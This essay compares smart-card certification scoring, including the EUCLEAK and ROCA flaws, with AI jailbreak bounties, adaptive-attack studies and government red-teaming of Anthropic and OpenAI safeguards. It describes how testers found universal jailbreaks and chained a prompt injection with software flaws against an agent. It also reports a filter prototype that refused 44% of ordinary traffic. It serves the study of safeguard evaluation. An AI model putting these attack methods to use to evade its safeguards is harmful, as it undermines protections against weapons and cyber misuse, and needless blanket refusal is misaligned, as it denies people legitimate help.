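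Roche couldn't choose or see the keys inside a YubiKey, so he developed the attack on a cheap card with a similar Infineon chip that let him load his own keys. An unofficial estimate of the score follows.

| Factor | Finding | Repeating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 5 | 3 | Two years with long pauses; afterwards a few minutes of measuring and up to a day of computing |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 | A new technique; afterwards a set of instructions |
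| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 | No confidential documents |
| Samples needed | 0 | 0 | A handful of devices |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 | An electromagnetic measuring station |
| Special test samples | 0 | – | Practice card on open sale |
| Total | 13 | 9 | 22 altogether |

A total of 22 is in the enhanced-basic range, nine points below the high level at which the chip was certified. Some of the entries are debatable. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes a request to the security company NCC Group to reproduce EUCLEAK as "particularly crafty" work, so repeating it may take an expert. One could also allow a week for the repetition and add one point for the length of the original project and two for the difficulty of working out which card to practise on. All these changes would bring the total to 28, which is still below the high level.

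### What the grade adds, and how it ages

An outsider could refute the certificate's claim. The point table replaces Herley's vague "sufficiently motivated attacker" with months, skills and prices, so both sides can calculate how much Roche's result counts against the certificate. The grade also avoids Böhme's objection, because it allows for exploitable flaws and rates only the effort needed to use them.

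A buyer can also compare that effort with what an attacker would gain. ENISA gives the example of a card that holds only its owner's key, which the bank cancels within days of a reported loss. An attack that takes a week is useless against that card. If every card holds the same key, an attack may be worthwhile even if it takes a year. The scoring reflects this, because an attack that recovers a master key common to all copies gets no points for repetition. The shared keys in Sequoia's and Brazil's voting machines would have scored badly for this reason.

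The point values are set by convention, including the rule that an expert counts exactly five times as much as a day. Two years of research earn at most one point more than two months. Evaluators usually estimate what repeating an attack would require, and may extrapolate from a partial attack. A difference of a point or two between products therefore means very little, though a total of 31 is still better evidence than the word "secure".

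The bigger limitation is that the laboratory can only score attacks that somebody has thought of. A high rating means the evaluators found no attack below 31 points. How strongly this counts as evidence against undiscovered attacks still depends on the test's detection probability.

Even a correct score goes out of date. Once the certification body decides that a technique is established, evaluators stop counting the time and expertise that went into inventing it. If someone with only proficient skills could now apply EUCLEAK to a similar chip in under a week, finding the attack would score 7 points instead of 13. The total would fall from 22 to 16, the bottom of the basic range, without any change to the chip. Cheaper tools and faster computers also lower scores, so ENISA expects to revise the tables from time to time.

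### ROCA, a weakness visible in public keys

An attacker could exploit an earlier flaw in Infineon's chips, known as ROCA, without touching the device. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, by Nemec, Sýs and colleagues, described the flaw in 2017. Roche counts the attack among the most important on certified chips in recent years.

RSA, a common method of encryption and signing, uses a public number that is the product of two secret primes. It is safe only if nobody can work out the primes from the product. Finding large primes is slow on a small chip, and Infineon's library took a shortcut by building each prime in the form

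$$p=kM+(65537^a \bmod M)$$

where $M$ is the product of many small primes, and $k$ and $a$ are random. This made the primes much less random than they looked. An ordinary large prime divided by $210=2\times3\times5\times7$ can leave any of 48 remainders, but Infineon's primes could leave only 12. Adding more small primes to the product narrows the choice much further. The researchers used this structure to adapt a factoring method that Don Coppersmith had published in 1996. They estimated that recovering a 2048-bit key would take at most 100 years on one processor core, or about five weeks on a thousand.

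The public keys show the same pattern, because multiplying two of the 12 remainders gives another of the 12. The chance that ten randomly chosen ordinary keys would all fit the pattern is about one in a million. An outsider who thought to check for the pattern could therefore have detected the problem from a few public keys. The faulty code dated from 2012 or earlier, and products containing it had passed Common Criteria evaluation.

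The state of knowledge only partly excuses the failure to catch ROCA. Nobody had published a way to apply Coppersmith's method to primes like these, but the method itself was two decades old. The terms of the evaluation may also have contributed. ENISA's current catalogue of attacks has sections on physical tampering, side channels and random number generators, but none on mathematically weak keys, and testers working mainly from such a list could easily concentrate on lasers and probes. Most of the fault seems to lie with the designers and testers, because a shortcut that removes randomness from secret keys should worry anyone who reads the code.

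### Eighty evaluations by one laboratory

EUCLEAK went unnoticed for longer. By Roche's count, the vulnerable part of Infineon's library went through about 80 evaluations between 2010 and 2024, at the moderate level for chips used in computers and at the high level for the others.

If the 80 evaluations had been independent, each with only a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it would have been about 1.7%. But the same laboratory, TÜViT, carried out all of them, often on closely related chips. An evaluator who had accepted the calculation once had little reason to re-examine it the next time. The 80 evaluations may therefore have provided only as much evidence as a few independent tests.

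The terms of the evaluation covered the attack, since measuring electromagnetic emissions is a standard part of the catalogue and the evaluators could read the source code. The terms also limited time, because an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product. Roche worked on and off for two years, giving up in the summer of 2023 and returning in 2024. But he had to work out the algorithm without the source code, and someone who had it could have skipped much of that effort.

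The laboratory has a better excuse, which is that the weakness may not have been known at the time. Roche believes that his was the first side-channel attack on this version of Euclid's algorithm. He quotes researchers who wrote in 2020 that, to the best of their knowledge, the algorithm was "considered safe" in a similar setting. Infineon had also added a defence, so the evaluators may have thought the timing differences were harmless.

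However, variable running time was already a known warning sign. Researchers had known since 2001 that leaking even a few bits of $k$ from several signatures can reveal the whole secret, and others had attacked a close relative of the algorithm. Roche noticed the uneven timing from outside and found it surprising in such a sensitive operation. The evaluators could reasonably have missed his full attack, but they should have questioned the timing and the short random number, as a second laboratory might well have done.

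### Cost, access and the European changes

The usual reply to EUCLEAK is that hardly anyone could carry it out. According to GCVE's vulnerability record *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), the attack "requires physical access and expensive equipment". An attacker has to get hold of the YubiKey, open its case, measure the chip and return the device in convincing condition before the owner notices. Each account needs its own measurements, and if the website also requires a password, the attacker has to steal that too. Roche advised people to keep using their YubiKeys because the devices still protect them against phishing, a much more common threat.

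This is a good answer for an ordinary owner, but it doesn't justify the certificate. Roche put the cost of his basic equipment at about €10,000, including the computer. For the YubiKey he used an oscilloscope that cost around €30,000 more, but he was confident that the cheaper one would have been enough. A high rating is supposed to cover attackers with physical possession of the chip and much more expensive tools. The answer is even weaker for ROCA, which needed only a public key and rented computing power.

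Roche told Infineon about the flaw in April 2024, and by July Infineon had a repair that made the random number as long as $k$. Infineon offered him a repaired chip to examine. He declined because the repair would have been hard to check without the source code, and left the job to the licensed laboratory. In the same month, one family of the chips received a new certificate that excluded the cryptographic libraries. A buyer who saw only that the chip was certified would not have known about the exclusion.

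Yubico had already switched to its own library in May, but the YubiKeys it had sold before then can't be updated, and Roche says most other devices with the flaw can't be either. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, some other products certified in Germany apparently had the flaw too, and met the security criteria again only with updated software.

Eurosmart (2022), which represents smart-card companies, called the "security erosion" of a chip's software inevitable, since a passport usually stays in use for ten years while researchers keep finding new attacks. A certificate therefore needs a date and a procedure for reassessing the chip.

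The European scheme now has firmer rules for this. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) revised the rules on keeping certificates valid and on the scheme's technical documents. ENISA's web page for the scoring document, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), dates the final version now in force to 16 December 2025. According to the recitals to an amendment of the scheme, reproduced on the European law website Europalov, a new threat can require a fresh assessment of an unchanged product. If the product fails, the certification body should withdraw the certificate and may issue another with a different scope.

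This should stop an old certificate from supporting a claim known to be false. But a reassessment starts only after someone recognises a new threat, and for EUCLEAK that took 14 years. Requiring a different laboratory to do every second or third evaluation would address that problem more directly.

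## Public contests to break an AI model's safeguards

Anyone with an account can attack an AI model's safeguards by typing, whereas attacking a smart card requires getting hold of one first. The safeguards include training that makes a model refuse certain requests, filters that check questions and answers, and monitoring for suspicious use. A jailbreak is a way of getting past them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have offered outsiders money for jailbreaks that would help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

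### Deciding what counts as a break

Someone has to decide what counts as breaking a model's safeguards, because the text a jailbroken model produces may be detailed, vague, wrong or already widely available. A voting machine is easier to judge because the total it reports is either right or wrong.

Participants in Anthropic's contests look for universal jailbreaks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) define one in *Constitutional Classifiers* as a method that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field and obtains highly detailed answers. They reason that making a weapon takes many steps and that a novice needs correct help with most of them. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a process required detailed answers at ten steps, the attacker would get all ten about 0.6% of the time. Real attackers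 would do better because they can try again or look elsewhere for the missing step.

The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that a jailbreak had to work on every question, because he thought one that worked on only some of them would still reveal worrying gaps. He has a point. A contest in which no one finds a universal jailbreak is evidence mainly about novices, since a trained chemist who is stuck on one step needs only one answer.

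Both sides need to agree on what counts as a successful attack before anyone attacks. In June 2026 a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's model Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic may well have been right, but the two sides hadn't agreed on a criterion beforehand, so they were partly arguing about what should count as a jailbreak.

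### The invited bounty

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic adds to a model. In the first version, one filter checked the user's question, and another checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop the answer partway. Anthropic trained both on examples it generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

To test a prototype, Anthropic ran a two-month bug bounty. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405. Sharma and colleagues count 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times. Participants knew how the system was built. They received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a method that got the model to answer all ten. A grading program compared each answer with what a model without safeguards would give, and passed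 answers that scored at least half as high. For most of the bounty, participants could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

Contestants sent in 113 reports, and none succeeded on all ten questions. Nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report succeeded on more than five. The researchers also thought that many high-scoring answers had exploited the grader and were less useful than their scores implied.

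The researchers estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate is based on usage logs and participants' own reports, which may be exaggerated. Anthropic paid $95,000, or about $20 an hour. This is far below Schneier's figure of $125 an hour for a competent analyst, and the researchers accept that better incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

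The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so few people would have wanted to use it. Blocking many attacks is easier with a filter that refuses this much ordinary traffic.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a programming error that let participants see a little more of an answer after the filter had flagged it. The researchers didn't count the report because the fault was in the installation, not the classifiers. That is fair if the claim is only about the classifiers, but the report refutes the claim that nobody could get the answers out of the system, because a real attacker could have exploited the same error.

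Anthropic's choice of questions also mattered. More than 30 reports passed the easiest question, but only four passed the hardest. Because a winner had to pass all ten, the hardest one or two largely determined whether anyone won.

### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to break a model's safeguards in a demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. The demonstration apparently used a newer version of the filters, which raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. In an earlier test of that version with a fixed set of 10,000 computer-generated attacks, 86% succeeded against the unguarded model and 4.4% against the guarded one, according to Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

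Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 conversations and about 3,700 hours of effort. A chart in the announcement gives 339 as the number who passed the first question, so the participant count probably leaves out people who tried that question and failed.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another had a borderline case, because the method had to be changed for some questions and needed parts of the answer to the last one. The other two used methods that didn't meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic, which had announced cash prizes only on the third day, paid the four a total of $55,000.

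If the demonstration had ended after five days, Anthropic could have truthfully reported that hundreds of people had attacked the system and none had succeeded.

Opening the contest to everyone may not explain the different results, because the filters, the subject and the number of questions had also changed, and participants now had an automatic grader that they could use repeatedly. The two results may not conflict, either. If both systems were equally strong and attackers found a universal jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average, 4,720 hours of attacks would still produce none about 28% of the time. This calculation treats hours of effort as random draws, which they aren't, but it shows how little the first result could rule out.

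### Later versions of the filters

In May 2025 Anthropic moved its participants to a new invitation-only bounty on Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media or public forums, so it might at least hear about attacks by people who never applied.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report tests of four versions in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They call a method high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

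| Version | Queries | High-risk methods | Methods that answered all eight | Reported time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the four |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the one |
| A cheap filter, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average for the five |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours for the one |

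The final version refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, a rate low enough for Anthropic to use it in a commercial product. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break it and did not find a universal jailbreak.

Finding no universal jailbreaks in the final version is weaker evidence than it looks, because its test was also the smallest of the four, at 198,000 queries. The first version yielded four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries. If the final version had been no better, and if queries are comparable between tests, its test would have found 1.1 on average and none about 32% of the time. The detection probability $d$ for a system that weak was therefore about 0.68.

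They may not be. Before the last two tests, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal methods and less for partial ones, replaced four of the questions and gave participants the old ones to practise on. These changes should have raised $d$. But the researchers' main measure is the number of high-risk methods per thousand queries, which falls if participants send more hopeless queries. Leaving out users whom the filters rarely blocked, as the researchers did, removes only people who weren't really attacking.

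Tests of the third version show that the bounty could miss a universal jailbreak. Bounty participants found none, but according to a footnote, expert attackers outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Government institutes also tested various versions. Without the footnote, a reader would have taken the bounty's failure to find a universal jailbreak in the third version as seriously as the same result for the fourth.

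### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run a series of similar contests. It says the first, for its ChatGPT agent, offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the agent to answer ten biological and chemical questions from a fresh conversation, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts. OpenAI set much the same terms for GPT-5, but also required the winning prompt to avoid triggering moderation. Testing of GPT-5 began on 16 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program*.

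The GPT-5.5 bounty of April 2026 cut the number of questions from ten to five and kept the $25,000 prize. It covered the model only in one product, Codex Desktop, according to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a standing private programme, added the newer GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward to $50,000.

Participants have to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement, which in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. OpenAI didn't say in its July announcement how many people had taken part in the earlier contests, how long they had worked or whether anyone had won, and it doesn't appear to have published this elsewhere.

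The bounties may still be very useful to OpenAI, which can fix whatever flaws participants find. But an outsider's $d$ includes the chance of hearing about a successful attack, and here that chance is close to zero. An outsider can't infer much from the doubled reward either, since OpenAI might have raised it because nobody had won, or because somebody had and it wanted to find more such methods.

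### Why a fixed list of attacks is a restriction

Contests are expensive, so researchers who propose a new safeguard usually test it against a list of attacks that worked on earlier models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined how reliable such tests are. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences, most of which had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero.

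Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent will read while working for somebody else. The defences added instructions to the model, trained it on known attacks, filtered its inputs and outputs, or set a hidden test that an attack should fail.

The team attacked each defence with methods that could adapt to it. One program learned by trial and error, in 32 sessions of five attempts for each task. Another kept a pool of promising attacks and improved them over up to 800 queries. The team also held an online competition in which more than 500 people attempted 40 challenges for $20,000 in prizes.

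Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. One had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a standard list but let through 96% of the adaptive attacks. Another let through all of them. The most resistant filter failed 71% of the time. A defence that relied on a hidden test failed 76% of the time when the attacking program had no information about it, and 95% of the time when the program had the published description.

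Against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, the standard list never succeeded, while the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases. Anyone who added a useless filter to that model and tested it with only the standard list could have reported a perfect score.

Testing against a fixed list of attacks doesn't let the attacker adapt after seeing what happened, as every real attacker can. It also lets the defender move last, because the attacks existed before the defence, and the defender may even have trained on them. Brazil's electoral court restricted adaptation more mildly when it rejected the new plans that investigators proposed during the test week. Under a fixed list, $d$ is close to zero for any weakness that nobody had exploited before the list was written.

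Anthropic's filters followed a similar course. They stopped nearly all the generated attacks, but not every participant in the public demonstration.

People were also better than programs at finding the first break. On the 29 challenges that both attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search program succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them attacked each challenge and the program had one run. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the program. Nasr and colleagues write that competitors beat every challenge, but in some the success rate per submission rounds to 0.0%, so an average over all attackers can make a broken defence look almost perfect.

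The study doesn't show that every defence is hopeless. Its attackers had large computing budgets, and the team deliberately didn't measure how hard each defence was to break. It also left out defences that fix an agent's plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, because the attacks were bound to fail against them on most of the chosen tasks. Such defences suit only some kinds of work. The twelve defences tested didn't include Constitutional Classifiers either.

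### Who may enter, and what the public hears

The contests differ most in who could enter and in what the organisers published.

| Term | Anthropic's first bounty | Anthropic's demonstration | OpenAI's bounties | Nasr and colleagues' competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 405 invited from 800 applicants | Open | Vetted applicants | Online, over 500 people |
| Tasks | Ten questions chosen by Anthropic | Eight questions chosen by Anthropic | Ten questions, later five, chosen by OpenAI | 40 challenges built from a public benchmark |
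| Money | Up to $15,000 a report | $10,000 and $20,000 prizes, later increased to $55,000 in all | $25,000, later $50,000 | $20,000 in all |
| Published | Participants, hours, partial successes | Participants, hours, winners | Terms; findings confidential | Success rates, including failures of the defences |

Organizers have good reason to choose participants carefully, because a successful attack on a biology safeguard may produce instructions that nobody should have. Contests can more easily admit anyone when the forbidden answers are harmless. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot exercise with NIST that accepted any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. Participants tried to make AI systems give bad dietary advice, invent travel plans and reveal the endings of films.

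Anthropic dealt with the danger partly by choosing questions whose answers would not be hazardous. This made the contest safer but less realistic, and Sharma and colleagues themselves recommend questions that a malicious person would need answered. An outside panel of biologists could choose the questions in confidence, so that the developer doesn't write the test for its own system.

Requiring invitations reduces the number of participants, but the Swiss test, with its 3,186 registrations, showed that a large number of participants is weak evidence by itself. A contest's value as evidence depends on whether the most capable attackers take part and have a reason to work hard.

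Contestants may fail hundreds of times, whereas in normal use a developer can investigate or close an account that keeps setting off its filters. Anthropic pointed out that in normal use it could also watch for such users and repair the filters, which it left unchanged during its demonstration. The demonstration therefore didn't test these compensating controls. Researchers who look for jailbreaks outside a contest, without an invitation, risk losing their accounts. If that risk deters them, the public doesn't learn what they would have found.

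Developers can easily defend keeping attack methods secret, at least until they have fixed the fault, but withholding a contest's results is harder to justify. Anthropic published the number of participants, the hours they spent and their best scores without revealing how to carry out the attacks, and OpenAI could do the same.

Even a well-run contest tests only whether prompts can get past the safeguards. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, complain that testers concentrate on the model and neglect the system and organisation around it. Even if every prompt fails, the contest provides no evidence about whether someone could steal the model's weights and run it without the filters, or whether an employee could switch the filters off.

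### Effort as a measure of security

A safeguard can be useful even if someone eventually breaks it. Anthropic claims that the few universal jailbreaks that get past its filters take far more effort to find, not that the filters stop all of them. The extra effort deters casual attackers and gives monitors more time to notice determined ones.

Nasr and colleagues give less weight to effort of this kind. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure in the cryptographic sense if a day's work on a cluster of ordinary graphics chips can break it. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different claims. Smart-card laboratories have long graded chips by how much effort the easiest known attack takes, and a similar grade for AI safeguards would be much more informative than reporting that nobody won a contest.

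The effort is hard to measure, though. The "over 3,000 hours" is the whole crowd's total, so it doesn't mean that one attacker would need more than a year of full-time work. The people who broke the first version in Cunningham and colleagues' tests needed 27 hours on average, but this average understates the effort because it leaves out everyone who failed. If 100 people each try for 30 hours and one succeeds after 27, the successful search took 27 hours, but the group spent about 3,000. At $125 an hour, the successful search costs $3,375 and the group's effort costs $375,000. An attacker with unusual talent faces something like the first price, and one who has to hire people without knowing who is good faces something like the second. Developers should publish both the total hours and the average for those who succeeded.

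An attack that gets past a model's safeguards can also make its answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks, of kinds that had got past the older filters, on difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. A novice who can't tell which answers are wrong would struggle to use them. The researchers warn that because the loss varied so much between the two attacks, attackers can probably find methods that reduce accuracy less.

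The smart-card method also scores finding an attack separately from repeating it, and this distinction matters even more for jailbreaks. A YubiKey thief with perfect instructions still needs the YubiKey and an oscilloscope, while someone with a copied jailbreak may only need to paste it in, until the developer notices and repairs the filter. The hours spent finding a jailbreak are therefore a poor indication of how much effort a second attacker would need.

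In 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that there was no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. It proposed a scale and opened a programme for reporting Fable 5 jailbreaks that would help with cyberattacks. Quartz (2026) reported that it was also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale with four parts: how much capability an attacker gains, how widely the gain applies, how easily someone could weaponise the jailbreak, and how easily others could discover the method. The last score can change quickly, because a method that took 100 hours to find is easy to discover once someone posts it on a forum.

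## Government testing of AI models under negotiated access

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test advanced AI models with far more access than contestants in a public bounty get. Developers have given them confidential documents, unreleased models and models without safeguards. The arrangements are voluntary, so developers have a say in the terms.

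The institutes run two kinds of test. In a safeguard test, a red team tries to get forbidden help out of a model, as in the public contests. In a capability test, the testers ask the model to do something dangerous, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and see how far it gets. The result is reassuring when the red team or the model fails, so the detection probability $d$ matters in both kinds of test. For a capability test, $d$ is the chance that the test would bring out a dangerous ability if the model had one.

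### Voluntary agreements and partial publication

CAISI is part of NIST and used to be called the US AI Safety Institute. Under that name it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 that gave it access to their major new models before and after release, according to ANSI's *US AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). In May 2026 it added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that it had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

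UK AISI says it works with developers to help governments understand the risks of AI and to help the developers make their systems more secure. Neither purpose requires publishing a model's test results.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a post about their first year or so of this work. The US government's statement, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), is three paragraphs long and refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings, as did AISI. The public therefore learned the results mainly from the companies whose products the institutes had tested. The companies did report serious flaws, but an outsider can't tell what they left out. AISI has since published some evaluations itself, including one of GPT-5.5.

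Developers also hire private testers, and OpenAI published parts of its contracts with them in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI offers to pay all of these testers and says that payment never depends on the results. Testers need OpenAI's written approval before they publish, and output from unreleased model versions counts as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, but the published clause doesn't limit its refusals to those grounds. It has approved critical work before. The government agreements may have different terms.

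### What the institutes found in 2025

In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser and other software on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system was built, and the team later attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws that, under certain circumstances, could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using during a session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

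At first the flaws seemed useless to an attacker, because the product's other security measures blocked the obvious ways to exploit them. The team then combined them with a prompt injection, which the agent followed, and got past those measures about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported that OpenAI's engineers initially thought the flaws were unexploitable. It was probably CAISI that thought so, because CyberScoop was summarising OpenAI's own post, which names CAISI.

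CAISI would have reported two harmless bugs if its terms had covered only conventional software flaws, and it might have missed the bugs if the terms had covered only prompt injection. The attack worked because the team included specialists in both fields and could combine what they found, as Aranha's team did with Brazil's voting machine in 2017.

Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters from the public contests. It also gave them models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, descriptions of the safeguards, a list of known weaknesses, and the scores the filters assigned to each attempt. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found several universal jailbreaks. One led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of repairing a single fault. The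 testers also built a program that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it became an effective universal one.

The filter scores probably helped a great deal. A tester who sees the score fall from 0.95 to 0.70 after changing a few words knows that the change helped and can build on it, while a contestant who sees only that the filter blocked an answer doesn't know whether the attempt came close. Testers can also compare a jailbroken answer with an unprotected model's full answer to judge how much of it the jailbreak recovered.

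Anthropic concluded that deeper access lets government testers find more sophisticated flaws. This is plausible, but Anthropic didn't have two equally skilled teams attack the same filters with different access, so the testers' skill may partly explain why they found more sophisticated flaws.

AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse was similar. From May to August 2025, AISI attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. AISI could read the written reasoning of the AI model that monitors conversations, and OpenAI stopped banning AISI's accounts for suspicious behaviour. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of flaws, and OpenAI says AISI considered the safeguards much stronger by the end.

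OpenAI pointed out that a real attacker would lack these advantages. Towards the end, AISI could find a universal jailbreak only by setting off the monitors many times, and OpenAI argued that anyone else who did this would probably be banned. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on bans to compensate for weaknesses in the filters, and OpenAI had switched bans off for the test. That was the right way to find flaws in the filters, but a red team would have to work with bans switched on to learn whether they would stop a determined attacker, who can open new accounts.

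### Safeguards that failed within hours

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping with cyberattacks. The red team found a universal jailbreak that produced forbidden content for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. The attack took six hours of expert work to develop, according to OpenAI's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release.

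OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI to check had a configuration problem, so AISI couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked. The model went on sale without AISI's confirmation that the jailbreak it had found was fixed. OpenAI also hired other red teams, and reports that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had found and verified. That result is evidence about those jailbreaks, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards block AISI's jailbreak or new ones.

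OpenAI's choice of the queries does little to weaken AISI's result. A developer presumably knows its own test questions and can prepare for them, so breaking the safeguards on all of them is strong evidence that the safeguards are vulnerable. If AISI had failed, the choice would have mattered much more, because the safeguards might have been weaker on questions that OpenAI hadn't thought of.

The pattern continued with GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026. This time AISI had grey-box access, which let it read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and see immediately how the filters had labelled each attempt. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks didn't seem to make the model less capable, unlike the two attacks on Anthropic's filters that lowered its model's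 accuracy on science questions. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak AISI reported, but AISI expects more testing to find similar ones.

That expectation is the most useful part of the result for an outsider. If a red team breaks each repaired version within hours, an outsider should assume that the latest version has a jailbreak too, even though nobody has published one yet.

OpenAI had also attacked GPT-5.6 with its own automated search, which used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a powerful graphics chip. The best universal jailbreak it found succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the same attack succeeded on none. That result applies only to one attack, which OpenAI already knew about when it made the repair, and Nasr and colleagues showed that the failure of a fixed attack like this is weak evidence of security. AISI's experts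 discovered more in a few hours of work than the automated search did.

### Matching the test to the attacker

OpenAI's advice for outside testers of its models, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), contains the principle "Safeguard testing should match the adversary." If a developer claims that its safeguards withstand experts, testers should use the strongest attack that experts could credibly mount within a stated budget, including any software the experts would write to support it. AISI's red team had done this with GPT-5.5, using OpenAI's own coding agent to write a program that applied the jailbreak automatically across the queries.

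A test with weaker attackers supports only a narrower claim, such as that the safeguards resist people typing simple prompts. OpenAI adds that testers with an unrealistically large budget may make a problem look more likely or severe than it is. The makers of voting machines in California had raised mainly this second concern. OpenAI deserves some credit for raising both, since the first makes its own tests harder to pass.

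Evaluators following the playbook report the claim they tested, the exact system and safeguards, the time and computing they used, and how they checked that the result was valid. These are nearly all the details that determine what a security test can show. But the playbook doesn't require developers to make precise claims. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes that model, released in September, as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6. The comparison doesn't specify an attacker, so it could still be true even if a red team broke Astra in an afternoon.

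OpenAI came closer to a testable claim in the card for GPT-5.6. It accepted that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and said it aimed to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort" finding one. AISI's results are strong evidence that OpenAI has not achieved this against attackers with AISI's skill and inside information, but it may have against skilled attackers with ordinary accounts. OpenAI could find out by giving a good red team only ordinary accounts, enforcing its usual bans, and publishing how many hours and accounts the team used.

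### Time and computing budgets

Testers often have little time before a release. Outside testers had under a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between two and three weeks with GPT-5. Anthropic gave Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, access to versions of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026 and released the model in early February. The terms for GPT-5.6 were better. Four private red teams had access from 3 June and tested for more than a month. They could also see much of what AISI saw of the monitor and filters.

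Most of these periods are shorter than the four weeks that Sequoia's red team had found too short. AI testers partly make up for this with experience from earlier models, which OpenAI gives as a reason for hiring the same red teams repeatedly. But the same team may keep overlooking the same thing, as the laboratory that evaluated Infineon's chips apparently did.

A short deadline matters most when the testers find nothing. AISI needed six hours to break GPT-5.5's safeguards, so an extra month would have added little to that finding. Deadlines also discourage testers from designing new tests for a new model, since building and checking the tests can take longer than the access lasts.

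Capability tests are also limited by how much computing the model may use. Testers measure this in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI tests hacking ability partly on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into in many steps. One range imitates a company network and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. When AISI raised the limit on its ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59%, and it was still rising at the highest limit.

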